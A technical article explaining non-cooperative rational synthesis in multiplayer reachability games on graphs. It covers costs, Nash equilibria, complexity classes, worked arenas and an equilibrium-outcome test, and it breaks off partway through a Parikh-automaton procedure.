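# Non-cooperative rational synthesis with a cost threshold

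## Games on graphs, costs and Nash equilibrium

Non-cooperative rational synthesis is a decision problem on the border between formal methods and game theory. One player, the system, announces a strategy and keeps to it. The other players, who make up its environment, have their own aims and respond with strategies that form a Nash equilibrium. The problem is to decide whether the system has a strategy that keeps its cost at or below a given threshold, whichever equilibrium the others play. In *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024) studied the version in which every player tries to reach a target at the lowest possible cost.

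### From a hostile environment to one with aims

The problem grew out of reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a reactive program from a description of what it should do. A reactive program, such as the controller of a lift or a power station, runs indefinitely, reading inputs and producing outputs. Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for digital circuits in 1962, with the requirements written in a formal logic. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied it for linear temporal logic, a language for statements about time such as "every request eventually gets a reply". In both versions, the circuit or program must meet its requirements whatever inputs arrive.

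Because the program must be correct whatever inputs arrive, synthesis can be treated as a game against an environment whose only aim is to make the program fail. A correct program is then a winning strategy, and building one amounts to solving a two-player game on a graph. In *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann explain the translation from temporal logic into such games.

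Brice's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, illustrates the idea with a hydroelectric dam. The controller decides when to release water and when to supply electricity, while the opponent controls the weather and the grid operator's requests. If the reservoir is high, a drought or a well-timed request for power might lower it, but rain would cause a flood, and the controller cannot rule out rain. A safe controller therefore releases water before the level gets that high. Although the weather has no intent, the model treats it as an opponent because the controller needs a guarantee against flooding, and a low probability of flooding would not be good enough.

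Worst-case analysis suits the weather better than it suits other agents. Brice extends the example from a single dam to the whole electricity grid, where consumers dislike power cuts and rival producers want to sell. Bruyère and colleagues consider systems that share their surroundings with autonomous robots and human operators. Worst-case analysis allows all these agents to act against their own interests solely to hurt the system. The system may then have no acceptable strategy, even when no agent with those interests would act this way.

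Bruyère and colleagues observe that a detailed model of how a person or a sophisticated robot behaves is hard to write down, while its overall goals are often much easier to state. Rational synthesis takes the goals as given and requires the system to perform well only against behaviour that serves them. This makes the guarantee weaker, because it does not hold if an agent has a goal that the designer left out of the model or pursues its goal badly.

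### Arenas, plays and strategies

The game takes place in an arena, a finite directed graph in which each vertex belongs to one player. A token starts at a fixed initial vertex. The owner of the token's current vertex chooses an outgoing edge, the token moves along it, and the owner of the next vertex then chooses. Players never move at the same time, there are no random events, and every player sees all previous moves.

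Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token never gets stuck, and a play is an infinite path through the arena. Plays are infinite because reactive programs have no scheduled end. A game that is effectively over stays at a vertex whose only edge leads back to itself. A history is a finite beginning of a play. A lasso is a play that consists of a finite path followed by one cycle repeated forever. Lassos matter because they can be described finitely even though they are infinite.

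A small arena from Bruyère and colleagues has three players: the system and two environment players, here numbered 1 and 2. The last column already shows the targets, which are the vertices each player is trying to reach.

| Vertex | Owner | Edges lead to | Target of |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ (start) | player 1 | v₁, v₂ | nobody |
| v₁ | system | v₂, v₃ | player 2 |
| v₂ | player 2 | v₄, v₅ | nobody |
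| v₃ | system | v₃ | system, player 1 |
| v₄ | system | v₄ | system, player 2 |
| v₅ | system | v₅ | player 1 |

A strategy for a player is a rule that picks the next edge after every history ending at one of that player's vertices. The choice may depend on the whole history, not just the token's current vertex. For instance, Player 2 can plan to move from v₂ to v₄ if the token came straight from v₀, and to v₅ if it came through v₁. This matters in games with several players because it lets one player reward or punish another for an earlier move.

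A memoryless strategy always takes the same edge from a given vertex. Finite-memory strategies lie between the two extremes. A machine can carry out such a strategy with a finite set of memory states, a rule for updating the state as the token moves, and a rule for choosing an edge based on the current state and vertex. Two states are enough for player 2's plan, since the machine only has to record whether the token has passed v₁.

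Player 2 has two memoryless strategies in this arena and four strategies in all, because two histories end at v₂. If an arena contains a cycle that players can leave, there can be infinitely many histories and strategies, and most of those strategies have no finite description. Brice notes that a physical computer cannot in general run such a strategy. Rational synthesis still allows all strategies, including those with unlimited memory, so an algorithm for the problem cannot simply try them one after another.

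A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. Because nothing is random, a profile determines exactly one play, called its outcome.

### Targets and costs

Each player i has a target, a set of vertices Tᵢ, and a weight function wᵢ that assigns a whole number, zero or more, to every edge. The cost of a play for player i is the sum of that player's weights up to the first visit to the target. For a play π₀π₁π₂… the definition reads

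costᵢ(π) = wᵢ(π₀, π₁) + wᵢ(π₁, π₂) + … + wᵢ(πₙ₋₁, πₙ), where n is the first position with πₙ in Tᵢ,

and costᵢ(π) = ∞ if the play never visits Tᵢ. Each player prefers a lower cost to a higher one. Players are mathematical objects, and to say that one of them "wants" something means only that the model ranks the plays for it in this way.

In this example, every edge has weight 1 for every player, and the play goes from v₀ through v₁ and v₂ to v₄, where it stays. The system first reaches its target at v₄, after three edges, so its cost is 3. Player 2 reaches a target at v₁, after one edge, so its cost is 1 regardless of how the play continues. Player 1's targets are v₃ and v₅, which the play never visits, so its cost is infinite.

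Now suppose the edge from v₁ to v₂ has weight 5 for the system and all other weights stay the same. The system's cost rises to 1 + 5 + 1 = 7, but the other two costs don't change because each player has its own weight function. Separate functions also allow one player's weights to measure hours and another's to measure money. If all weights are zero, a player's cost is 0 if it reaches its target and infinite otherwise, which is a win-or-lose objective.

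Bruyère and colleagues exclude negative weights because a game that has them can lack a Nash equilibrium, even with only one player. Suppose the player can go round a loop of weight −1 as often as it likes before moving on to its target. Every extra lap lowers its cost, so it has no best strategy, which an equilibrium would require.

### What a player can guarantee against everyone else

Before asking what players will do, it helps to know what each of them can secure alone. Fix a player i and a vertex v, and let all the other players unite with the single purpose of making player i's cost as high as possible. The result is a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The coalition value Valᵢ(v) is the lowest cost that player i can guarantee from v in this game:

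Valᵢ(v) = inf over σᵢ of sup over σ₋ᵢ of costᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) = sup over σ₋ᵢ of inf over σᵢ of costᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

Here σᵢ ranges over the strategies of player i, σ₋ᵢ ranges over the joint strategies of the other players, and the costs are those of plays starting at v. Player i commits to a strategy first in the first expression, and the coalition does so in the second. The two values are equal in these games, so neither side loses by revealing its strategy in advance. Both sides also have memoryless optimal strategies.

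An algorithm can compute all these values in polynomial time. A variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path method will do, working backwards from the target:

1. Give every vertex in player i's target the value 0.
2. For a vertex that player i owns, consider the edges to vertices that already have a value, and take the smallest sum of edge weight and value.
3. For a vertex that the coalition owns, wait until all its successors have values, and take the largest such sum.
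4. Among the candidates from steps 2 and 3, make the smallest one final, and repeat until no candidates remain.
5. Give every vertex that is left over the value ∞.

The coalition's vertices have to wait because the coalition prefers to move to a vertex from which player i never reaches its target, if there is one. *Games on Graphs* (2026), a textbook coordinated by Nathanaël Fijalkow, covers algorithms for many other games in this family.

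In the example, with all weights equal to 1, player 2 has value 0 at v₁ and v₄ and value 1 at v₂. The vertex v₀ belongs to the coalition, and the sums there are 1 through v₁ and 2 through v₂. The coalition picks the larger, so the value at v₀ is 2.

The system's coalition value at the start is infinite, because player 1 can move from v₀ to v₂ and player 2 can then move to v₅, which is outside the system's target. A designer who guards against the worst case would therefore have to report that no threshold is achievable. But this play requires player 2 to move to v₅, where its own cost is infinite, when it could instead reach its target v₄ in one step.

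### Nash equilibrium

To rule out behaviour of that kind one needs a definition of rational play, and when several players have different aims the definition cannot be "play the best strategy", because what is best for one player depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can lower its own cost by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, a profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy τᵢ,

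costᵢ(σ) ≤ costᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ),

where the right-hand side is player i's cost when it alone switches to τᵢ. In rational synthesis the condition applies to the environment players only, since the system has already committed itself.

The definition considers only changes by one player at a time, not changes that two players make together. A game may also have several equilibria with very different outcomes. In an example from Brice, Adélaïde and Barthélémy can sign a document one after the other, and both profit if and only if both have signed. Restated with costs, each player's target is the fully signed document, and each step has weight 1. If both plan to sign, each has a cost of 2, and neither can do better.

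If both instead plan to refuse, each has an infinite cost, but this is also an equilibrium. If only Adélaïde changes her mind and signs, Barthélémy still refuses and she gains nothing. If only Barthélémy changes his, the document never reaches him. This equilibrium looks odd because Barthélémy would do better to sign if the document did arrive. Anyone whose costs depended on Barthélémy's signature could not rely on getting it just because the two were playing an equilibrium.

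### How hard a problem is

Most results about rational synthesis give the complexity class of a decision problem, which is a problem with a yes-or-no answer. The class describes how the time or memory needed to solve the problem grows with the size of the input.

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. One can quickly check a list of 300 names by looking up all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a list significantly faster than by trying every group of 300. coNP contains the problems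 for which every "no" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time.

PSPACE allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory. EXPTIME allows time exponential in a polynomial of the input size. NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, in which certificates may be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time. P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, PSPACE in EXPTIME, and EXPTIME in NEXPTIME. Like NP, coNP contains P and is contained in PSPACE.

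A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would yield a fast one for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. For some problems, including rational synthesis with several environment players and costs, nobody yet knows whether such an algorithm exists.

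An EXPTIME-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, because P and EXPTIME are known to differ. As of December 2026, no one had proved that P and NP differ, so an NP-hard problem might still have one.

NP-completeness also doesn't by itself mean that the running time has to grow like 2ⁿ. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that beats every such bound for 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas. Computational Complexity noted that the method yields nothing new for subset sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. The best algorithms for subset sum still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for a list of n numbers. Brice cautions that programmers often use exponential-time algorithms in practice, sometimes preferring them to polynomial ones that are cumbersome to write or slow on small inputs.

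Bruyère and colleagues measure input size with weights and thresholds written in binary, so a number c takes up only about log₂ c digits. One million, for example, needs 20 digits. An algorithm that adds and compares such numbers, like the backward computation of coalition values, still runs in polynomial time, but one that counts up to c in single steps takes time exponential in the length of the input.

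Plays can also be that long. In another example from Bruyère and colleagues, an environment player may loop at the starting vertex as often as it likes before moving to a vertex that is the target of both players. Every step costs the system 1 and the environment player nothing, so the environment player has no reason to hurry. Any play that reaches the target with a system cost above c has more than c steps. If c has 100 binary digits, no computer could write out such a play vertex by vertex, so an algorithm searching for one has to use a compressed description. A controller that has to track the system's exact cost so far, from 0 up to c, also needs c + 1 memory states for that purpose alone.

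## The problem: one strategy, every equilibrium, one threshold

An instance of non-cooperative synthesis consists of an arena with a starting vertex, a target and a weight function for every player, and a threshold c, which is a whole number. The system is player 0, and the environment players are 1, …, t. Before the first move the system announces a strategy σ₀, and it may not change this strategy in reaction to what the others do. An equilibrium response to σ₀ is a choice of strategies σ₁, …, σₜ for the environment players such that

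costᵢ(σ₀, σ₁, …, σₜ) ≤ costᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every i from 1 to t and every strategy τᵢ of player i.

Here σ₋ᵢ includes the system's strategy σ₀. Bruyère and colleagues call the complete profile a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium. The inequality leaves out i = 0, so the system's strategy need not be a best reply to the others' strategies.

The problem is to decide whether

there is a strategy σ₀ such that cost₀(σ₀, σ₁, …, σₜ) ≤ c for every equilibrium response (σ₁, …, σₜ) to σ₀.

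A strategy σ₀ is a solution exactly when, in every response that costs the system more than c, at least one environment player could lower its own cost by switching to another strategy. The system can therefore allow plays that cost it more than c, as long as some environment player always has a reason to deviate from them.

### Three questions about one arena

Two other problems have almost the same wording and quite different answers.

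| Problem | What the system's strategy must achieve |
|---|---|
| Worst-case control | cost at most c in every response |
| Cooperative synthesis | cost at most c in at least one equilibrium response |
| Non-cooperative synthesis | cost at most c in every equilibrium response |

An arena with a single environment player is enough to separate them. The environment player controls v₀, where play starts, and the system controls a and b.

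| Edge | Weight for the system | Weight for the environment player |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ to L | 1 | 3 |
| v₀ to a | 1 | 1 |
| v₀ to b | 1 | 1 |
| a to x | 1 | 4 |
| b to y | 1 | 2 |
| b to z | 3 | 1 |

Each of the vertices L, x, y and z has a single outgoing edge, back to itself. L is a target of the environment player only, and x, y and z are targets of both players.

The system has a real choice only at b, so it has two strategies. The environment player's cost is 3 if it moves to L and 1 + 4 = 5 if it moves to a. If it moves to b, its cost is 1 + 2 = 3 when the system has announced y and 1 + 1 = 2 when the system has announced z. With only one environment player, an equilibrium response is one that gives this player its lowest available cost.

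| System announces | Environment player's cost by L, a, b | Equilibrium outcomes | System's cost in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 3, 5, 3 | L; b then y | ∞; 2 |
| z | 3, 5, 2 | b then z | 4 |

In the worst case the system's cost is infinite, because the environment player can move to L whatever the system announces. In the cooperative case, the system announces y and the environment player moves to b, which gives the system a cost of 2, the lowest of any play in this arena. Announcing y does not work for non-cooperative synthesis, because the environment player does just as well by moving to L. The system has to announce z instead, which makes b strictly better than L for the environment player but raises the system's cost to 4.

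A cooperative environment player breaks ties in the system's favour but does not accept a higher cost to help it. For example, the play through a and x would also give the system a cost of only 2, but it is never an equilibrium outcome, because the environment player would have cost 5 on that play and can get 3 at L.

A small change to the cost of the edge from v₀ to L makes the gap disappear or widen. If that edge cost the environment player 4, then announcing y would make b strictly better than L, and the cooperative and non-cooperative costs would both be 2. If it cost 2, the environment player would choose L when the system announced y, and announcing z would produce a tie. The best cooperative cost would then be 4, and the system could not achieve any threshold non-cooperatively.

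### Where the two versions come from

The cooperative version is older. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) expresses the objectives of the system and of the other agents in linear temporal logic. A solution there consists of a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for every other agent. The resulting play must satisfy the system's objective and, with the system's strategy fixed, the suggested strategies must form an equilibrium of a kind chosen by the user of the method.

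The motivating example is a peer-to-peer network with two agents, each of which wants to download infinitely often and gains nothing by uploading. One agent can download only while the other uploads, so neither can guarantee its objective against a hostile partner. Suppose one agent "declares and follows" tit for tat: it uploads at the first step and then copies its partner's previous action. The partner can then keep downloading only if it also keeps uploading.

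To explain why the agents would follow the suggestions, Fisman and colleagues compare a suggested profile to a technical standard published by a body such as the IEEE. A programmer who implements the standard tends to assume that other programs implement it too, and if the standard is an equilibrium, nobody gains by departing from it. This is a good argument for settings that have such a standard.

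In *Synthesis with Rational Environments*, Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2014) dropped the suggestions. Their algorithm returns a strategy for the system only, and the system's objective has to hold in every equilibrium that contains this strategy. In the journal version (2016), they call this "strong" rational synthesis and argue for it because a rational agent may follow a different strategy that is just as good for it as the suggested one, and because sometimes there is no channel through which to suggest anything. Bruyère and colleagues adapted rational synthesis, both with and without suggestions, from temporal logic to costs and from simultaneous moves to arenas in which players take turns.

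Kupferman and colleagues give a simple case in which the two versions have different answers. One agent controls the signals p and q and is content if either ever occurs. Another controls r and s and is content if either of those ever occurs. The system needs both p and r. If it can suggest that the agents send p and r, they have no reason to refuse. But they would be just as content to send q and s, and no strategy of the system can change that.

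In their second example, a file-sharing network, the system decides who may download, and an agent may download only if the other agent uploaded in the previous step. The system's objective is that this rule holds and that both agents upload infinitely often, while each agent wants to download infinitely often. If both agents play tit for tat, all three achieve their objectives. It is also an equilibrium for neither agent ever to upload, because neither can obtain a download by starting to upload alone, but then the system fails to achieve its objective. Kupferman and colleagues conclude that the non-cooperative problem has no solution.

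That conclusion is correct if the system cannot break the download rule. In the formal version, though, the rule is only part of the system's objective, so the system can threaten to break it. It announces that both agents may download as long as both upload at every step. Whichever agent skips an upload first will never download again, and the other may download at every step from then on. (If both skip at the same step, the system shuts out only the first agent.) An agent that uploads at every step is now certain of its downloads. In every equilibrium, therefore, both agents download infinitely often, which can only happen if both upload at every step. The system's objective holds in all equilibria, and the system never has to carry out its threat.

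### Two environment players

With several environment players, different equilibria can arise even when no player has a choice between two equally good options at the start. Bruyère and colleagues illustrate this with the three-player arena from the previous section. Player 1 (targets v₃ and v₅) chooses at v₀, the system (targets v₃ and v₄) at v₁, and player 2 (targets v₁ and v₄) at v₂. Every edge has weight 1.

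Suppose first that the system announces the move from v₁ to v₂. Four plays are then possible.

| Play | System's cost | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ v₂ v₅ | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | no |
| v₀ v₁ v₂ v₅ | ∞ | 3 | 1 | yes |
| v₀ v₁ v₂ v₄ | 3 | ∞ | 1 | yes |
| v₀ v₂ v₄ | 2 | ∞ | 2 | yes |

The play v₀ v₂ v₅ is not an equilibrium outcome because player 2 could move to v₄ instead and lower its cost from infinity to 2.

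The play v₀ v₁ v₂ v₅ is one if player 2 plans to move to v₅ when the token has come through v₁, and to v₄ when it has come straight from v₀. Player 2 has already reached a target at v₁, so nothing it does later changes its cost. Player 1 has a cost of 3, and if it moved straight to v₂, it would never reach a target. If player 2 planned to move to v₅ on both routes, player 1 would move straight to v₂ and reduce its cost to 2.

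The remaining two plays are equilibrium outcomes if player 2 plans to move to v₄ on both routes. Player 1's cost is then infinite on either route, so it cannot gain by switching and may choose either one. Player 2 cannot get a cost below 1 on the longer route or below 2 on the shorter one.

One of these equilibria has infinite cost for the system, so the announcement fails for every threshold. It does work as a cooperative solution with c = 2, because of the play v₀ v₂ v₄.

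Now suppose the system announces the move from v₁ to v₃. Player 1 can then reach v₃ through v₁ at a cost of 2. The play v₀ v₂ v₄ is no longer an equilibrium outcome, because player 1 would leave it for that route. The play v₀ v₂ v₅ would cost player 1 the same 2, but player 2 would leave it for v₄. Only v₀ v₁ v₃ remains, and it costs the system 2. This announcement therefore solves the non-cooperative problem with c = 2. No strategy can achieve a lower cost, because every play needs at least two edges to reach the system's target. So the two versions of the problem can have the same best cost but different sets of acceptable strategies.

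### Leaders, followers and ties

Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) defines it as a game in which leaders commit to a strategy beforehand and followers choose theirs after observing the commitment. Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin (2020), in *The Adversarial Stackelberg Value in Quantitative Games*, studied one leader and one follower on a graph and linked this setting to synthesis. Their cooperative value is the most the leader can obtain if it also picks the follower's best response, and their adversarial value is the most it can guarantee whichever best response the follower plays. These correspond to cooperative and non-cooperative synthesis, respectively.

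For games in which everyone moves just once, the usual terms are "optimistic" and "pessimistic". *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018) treats a leader whose followers observe its commitment and then play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, possibly the worst one for the leader. Non-cooperative synthesis has the same setting, but is played on a graph. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2018) recommends looking at the optimistic and pessimistic results together, because they are the best and worst the leader can expect.

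*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) argues that whether so much pessimism is reasonable depends on the number of followers. A single follower that is indifferent between its best responses loses nothing by choosing the one that suits the leader, so the leader might count on that choice. Several followers are usually not indifferent between their equilibria, and they may even all prefer another equilibrium to the leader's favourite.

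This happens in the three-player arena. When the system announces the move to v₂, the best equilibrium outcome for the system is v₀ v₂ v₄, where player 1 has infinite cost and player 2 has cost 2. In the equilibrium v₀ v₁ v₂ v₅, their costs are 3 and 1, so both are better off, but the system's cost is infinite. If the system expected its best outcome, it would be relying on both players to settle for the outcome that is worse for each of them.

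The favour is more plausible with a single environment player, but in the example with L it is not worth the risk, because the system would save 2 if the favour came and would never reach its target if it didn't. Announcing y also relies on the environment player's costs being exactly as modelled. If its cost at L were even slightly lower, it would strictly prefer to go there, whereas if the system announced z, it would still prefer b as long as the error stayed below 1. Filiot and colleagues make a similar point about software, where a designer wants a program that copes with many rational ways of using it.

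### From a threshold to the smallest achievable cost

The problem has a yes-or-no answer for each c, and the answers are monotone. A strategy that keeps the system's cost at or below c in every equilibrium also keeps it at or below c + 1. Either no threshold is achievable, or the achievable ones are all the whole numbers from some smallest value c* upwards, where

c* = min over σ₀ of sup over equilibrium responses to σ₀ of cost₀.

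The minimum c* exists because every non-empty set of whole numbers has a least element, so some strategy achieves it. In the example with L, the answer is "no" up to c = 3 and "yes" from c = 4. Other measures of success do not guarantee that any strategy achieves the optimum. For long-run average payoffs, Filiot and colleagues found games in which the leader can get arbitrarily close to the adversarial value but never reach it. Brice therefore defines the Stackelberg value as the supremum of the achievable thresholds rather than their maximum.

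If we have a procedure for the yes-or-no question, we can find c* by trying the thresholds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the answer is "yes", then using binary search between the last two thresholds. This takes about 2 log₂ c* questions. If no threshold is achievable, the doubling never stops unless we know an upper bound that holds whenever c* is finite.

Requiring the system's cost to stay within a threshold in every equilibrium is stricter than requiring it to be finite. In the earlier example, the environment player can loop for free while each step costs the system 1. The environment player eventually moves to the shared target in every equilibrium, because looping forever would give it infinite cost, so the system's cost is always finite. But for every threshold c, there is an equilibrium in which the environment player loops more than c times, so the answer is "no" for every threshold.

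The neighbouring problems provide bounds on c*. A strategy that keeps the cost at or below c against all behaviour also does so in every equilibrium, so c* is at most the system's coalition value at the start. If an equilibrium exists, a strategy that meets the threshold in every equilibrium meets it in at least one, so c* is at least the best cooperative cost. In the example with L, the upper bound is infinity, the lower bound is 2, and c* is 4.

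### A binding announcement

Announcing a strategy does no harm in a zero-sum game, but in rational synthesis the system needs the announcement. In the example, the environment player moves to b because the system announced z. Once there, the system would prefer to go to y at a cost of 1 instead of z at a cost of 3. If the environment player foresaw this, it would expect a cost of 3 through b, no less than at L, and would have no reason to choose b. The announced strategy is therefore not part of any Nash equilibrium in which the system may also switch. It achieves its cost of 4 only because the system cannot change its strategy after announcing it and the environment player knows this.

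The assumption is often natural for a program, since an installed controller does what its code prescribes. It becomes doubtful when the owner can update the code during the interaction, or when the other agents cannot inspect it. An environment player that has not observed the system's choice between y and z has no particular reason to prefer b, and the guarantee does not cover its behaviour.

### When no equilibrium exists

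A condition on every equilibrium response holds automatically if no equilibrium response exists. A system could then "solve" the problem by making rational behaviour impossible, which Brice calls the temptation of chaos. In one of Brice's examples, with long-run averages and a stricter notion of equilibrium, the leader receives 0 in every play. Its only strategy still counts as guaranteeing more than 1, because there is no rational response.

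Bruyère and colleagues point out that when costs are whole numbers or infinity, a single environment player always has a response of least cost, whatever the system announces. The system cannot keep offering a lower cost for each further step of delay, because a whole number can fall only finitely many times before it reaches zero. Long-run averages, however, can keep rising towards a limit without reaching it. Brice shows that with these payoffs, a leader with unlimited memory can reward the follower for delaying a certain move, as long as the follower eventually makes it, so that every plan of the follower has a better one.

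An equilibrium response also always exists when there are several environment players. Once σ₀ is fixed, each environment player has, after every history, a lowest cost that it can guarantee against the others. Let each player play to guarantee this cost, and switch strategy whenever the others' moves let it guarantee a lower one. The guaranteed costs are whole numbers, so they can decrease only finitely often, and in the resulting play no player's cost exceeds what it could have guaranteed at any point. If a player deviates from this play, the others cooperate to make its cost at least what it could have guaranteed at that point. No player gains by deviating, so the profile is an equilibrium response.

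Negative weights bring the difficulty back. In one construction by Bruyère and colleagues, an environment with several goals can always improve on a play by going round a loop once more. A strategy of the system then counts as a solution because the environment has no rational response to it. When no exact equilibrium exists, Brice relaxes rationality to the smallest ε for which there are responses where no player can gain more than ε by switching. The leader must then meet its threshold against all of these responses.

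## Recognising an equilibrium outcome and checking a given strategy

Checking from the definition that a system strategy meets its threshold would mean going through every combination of environment strategies that forms an equilibrium, and there can be infinitely many. Plays are easier to work with than strategies, and coalition values give a simple test for whether a play can be an equilibrium outcome. This test is enough to check a given strategy and to solve cooperative synthesis, but not to solve non-cooperative synthesis.

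### A test based on coalition values

Let π = π₀π₁π₂… be a play from the starting vertex. There is a system strategy with an equilibrium response whose outcome is π if and only if

costᵢ(πₙπₙ₊₁…) ≤ Valᵢ(πₙ)

for every environment player i and every position n such that player i owns πₙ and the play has not yet visited player i's target. The left-hand side is the cost that player i still has ahead of it on the play. The right-hand side is its coalition value, with the system counted as part of the coalition.

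*On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2019) proves this for games in which every edge has weight 1 and no player commits to a strategy in advance. Bruyère and colleagues use it with arbitrary non-negative weights and drop the inequality for the system, because the system's strategy need not be a best reply.

In the three-player arena of the earlier sections, player 1's coalition value at v₀ is infinite, because the system and player 2 can bring the token to v₄ whichever way player 1 moves. Player 1's inequality therefore holds on every play. Player 2 has value 1 at v₂, so a play that goes straight from v₀ to v₂ must continue to v₄. If the token comes through v₁, player 2 has already reached a target, so there is nothing to check. Of the five plays in the arena, only v₀ v₂ v₅ fails.

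An example from Brihaye and colleagues has two players and no system. Player 2 moves first and can either reach its own target in 3 steps or hand the token to player 1 in 1 step. Player 1 can then reach its own target in 1 step or a shared target in 2. The play to the shared target would cost each player 3. It fails the test because player 1's remaining cost is 2 at a vertex where it can guarantee 1. One play that passes goes to player 2's own target first, then back to the start and on to player 1's own target. Player 2's cost is again 3, but player 1's is 6.

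### Why the test is correct

Suppose the inequality fails for player i at position n. Player i can then follow π as far as πₙ and switch to its optimal strategy against the coalition. From πₙ onwards, its cost is at most Valᵢ(πₙ) whatever the others do, which is less than its cost from staying on π. Its cost before πₙ is unchanged, so player i gains by deviating from any profile with outcome π. Hence π is not an equilibrium outcome under any system strategy.

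Now suppose all the inequalities hold. Let every player follow π as long as the others do. If environment player i is the first to leave π, at position n, all the others switch to a joint strategy that is optimal against player i and keep to it for the rest of the game. Player i's total cost is then at least

wᵢ(π₀…πₙ) + Valᵢ(πₙ) ≥ wᵢ(π₀…πₙ) + costᵢ(πₙπₙ₊₁…) = costᵢ(π),

where wᵢ(π₀…πₙ) is the weight that player i has collected up to πₙ. If player i reached its target before leaving, its cost no longer changes. Either way it gains nothing, so the environment's strategies form an equilibrium response to the system's.

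The punishment requires little memory. *Games on Graphs* and similar works treat finite arenas, but *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2023) shows more generally that the coalition has a memoryless strategy that is optimal from every vertex, provided each vertex the coalition controls has finitely many successors. The players only need to remember where they are on π and who left it. Brihaye and colleagues show that if π is a lasso, the number of memory states can be proportional to the length of the lasso plus the number of players.

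The system takes part in the punishment, even when this greatly raises its own cost. It can do so because the punishment is part of the strategy it announces and the equilibrium condition does not apply to it. The other punishers may also raise their own costs. A Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can improve on the actual outcome by deviating alone, so the punishers' costs after a deviation that never happens do not matter.

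### Building the strategy into the arena

In verification, the system's strategy is given as a finite-state machine. Applying the test to the original arena would give the wrong answer, because the coalition values there assume that the system punishes a deviation in the most damaging way, while the given strategy may prescribe a much milder response. The strategy may also treat a player differently at the same vertex depending on earlier moves, so a vertex need not have a single value under it.

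The product of the arena and the machine solves both problems. Its vertices are pairs (v, m) of an arena vertex and a memory state. Each arena edge from v to v′ gives an edge from (v, m) to (v′, m′), where m′ is the machine's next memory state. The weights stay the same, and (v, m) is a target of a player whenever v is. At the system's vertices, the product keeps only the edge that the machine selects, which leaves the system no choices. The test, with coalition values computed in the product, therefore recognises exactly the equilibrium outcomes under the given strategy.

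The strategies in the three-player arena are memoryless, so the product is the arena with one edge removed. If the system announces the move from v₁ to v₃, player 1's value at v₀ falls from infinity to 2, because the system can no longer block the route through v₁. The play v₀ v₂ v₄, which passed in the original arena, now fails because it costs player 1 more than 2. Only v₀ v₁ v₃ passes, at a cost of 2 to the system. If the system announces the move to v₂ instead, player 1's value remains infinite and three plays pass. In one of them, v₀ v₁ v₂ v₅, the system never reaches its target.

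In general, a given strategy fails if and only if the product contains a play that passes the test and costs the system more than c. We call such a play a bad outcome.

The same method can handle many strategies at once. In *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) allow machines that leave some moves or memory updates open, because protocols often give their implementers some freedom. A machine with a single memory state that permits every edge describes all the system's strategies, both memoryless and history-dependent. Verification then checks that every permitted strategy meets the threshold in every equilibrium response.

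In Brice and colleagues' product, an extra player called Demon makes the choices that the machine leaves open. Demon gets the same payoff from every play, so it never has a reason to deviate. Bruyère and colleagues leave these choices to the system, which has the same effect. The test suits this more general problem because verification fails if some permitted strategy has an equilibrium response that costs the system more than c, and the test recognises the plays that arise from some system strategy with an equilibrium response.

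### Bad outcomes that are too long to write down

Bad outcomes can be too long to simply write down as a lasso and check. In the earlier example, the environment player can loop for free while each lap costs the system 1. The environment player's value at the start is 0, so every play that eventually leaves the loop passes the test, and the bad outcomes are those with more than c laps.

A list of how often the play uses each edge is much shorter. For c = 1,000,000, the list could contain 1,000,001 uses of the loop and one use of the edge to the target. In a larger graph, such a list describes a real path if its edges are connected and the token enters every vertex as often as it leaves it, except at the two ends of the path. A player's total weight is the sum of each edge's weight multiplied by its number of uses, so the order of the edges does not matter.

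Parikh automata make this idea precise. A Parikh automaton is a finite automaton whose transitions each carry a tuple of whole numbers. It adds up these tuples as it reads a word, and accepts if it ends in an accepting state and the total satisfies given linear conditions, such as "the third number is at least c + 1". Deciding whether a Parikh automaton accepts any word is NP-complete when the numbers are written in binary. The existence of an accepted word therefore has a certificate of polynomial length, even if the word itself is exponentially long.

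Bruyère and colleagues use such automata to search for a bad outcome in the product:

1. Guess which players reach their targets. For every other player, delete its target. If it is an environment player, also delete each of its vertices at which its coalition value is finite, since it would leave the play there.
2. Guess the order of certain landmarks along the play. These are the first visits to the targets and, for each environment player that has yet to reach its target, the first visits to its own vertices with finite value.
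3. From each of these vertices, count the owner's weights until its target. The total must be no larger than the coalition value at the vertex. Later visits need no counter, because the remaining cost cannot have grown.
4. Count the system's weights until its target. The total must be at least c + 1. If the play never reaches the system's target, its cost is infinite and no count is necessary.
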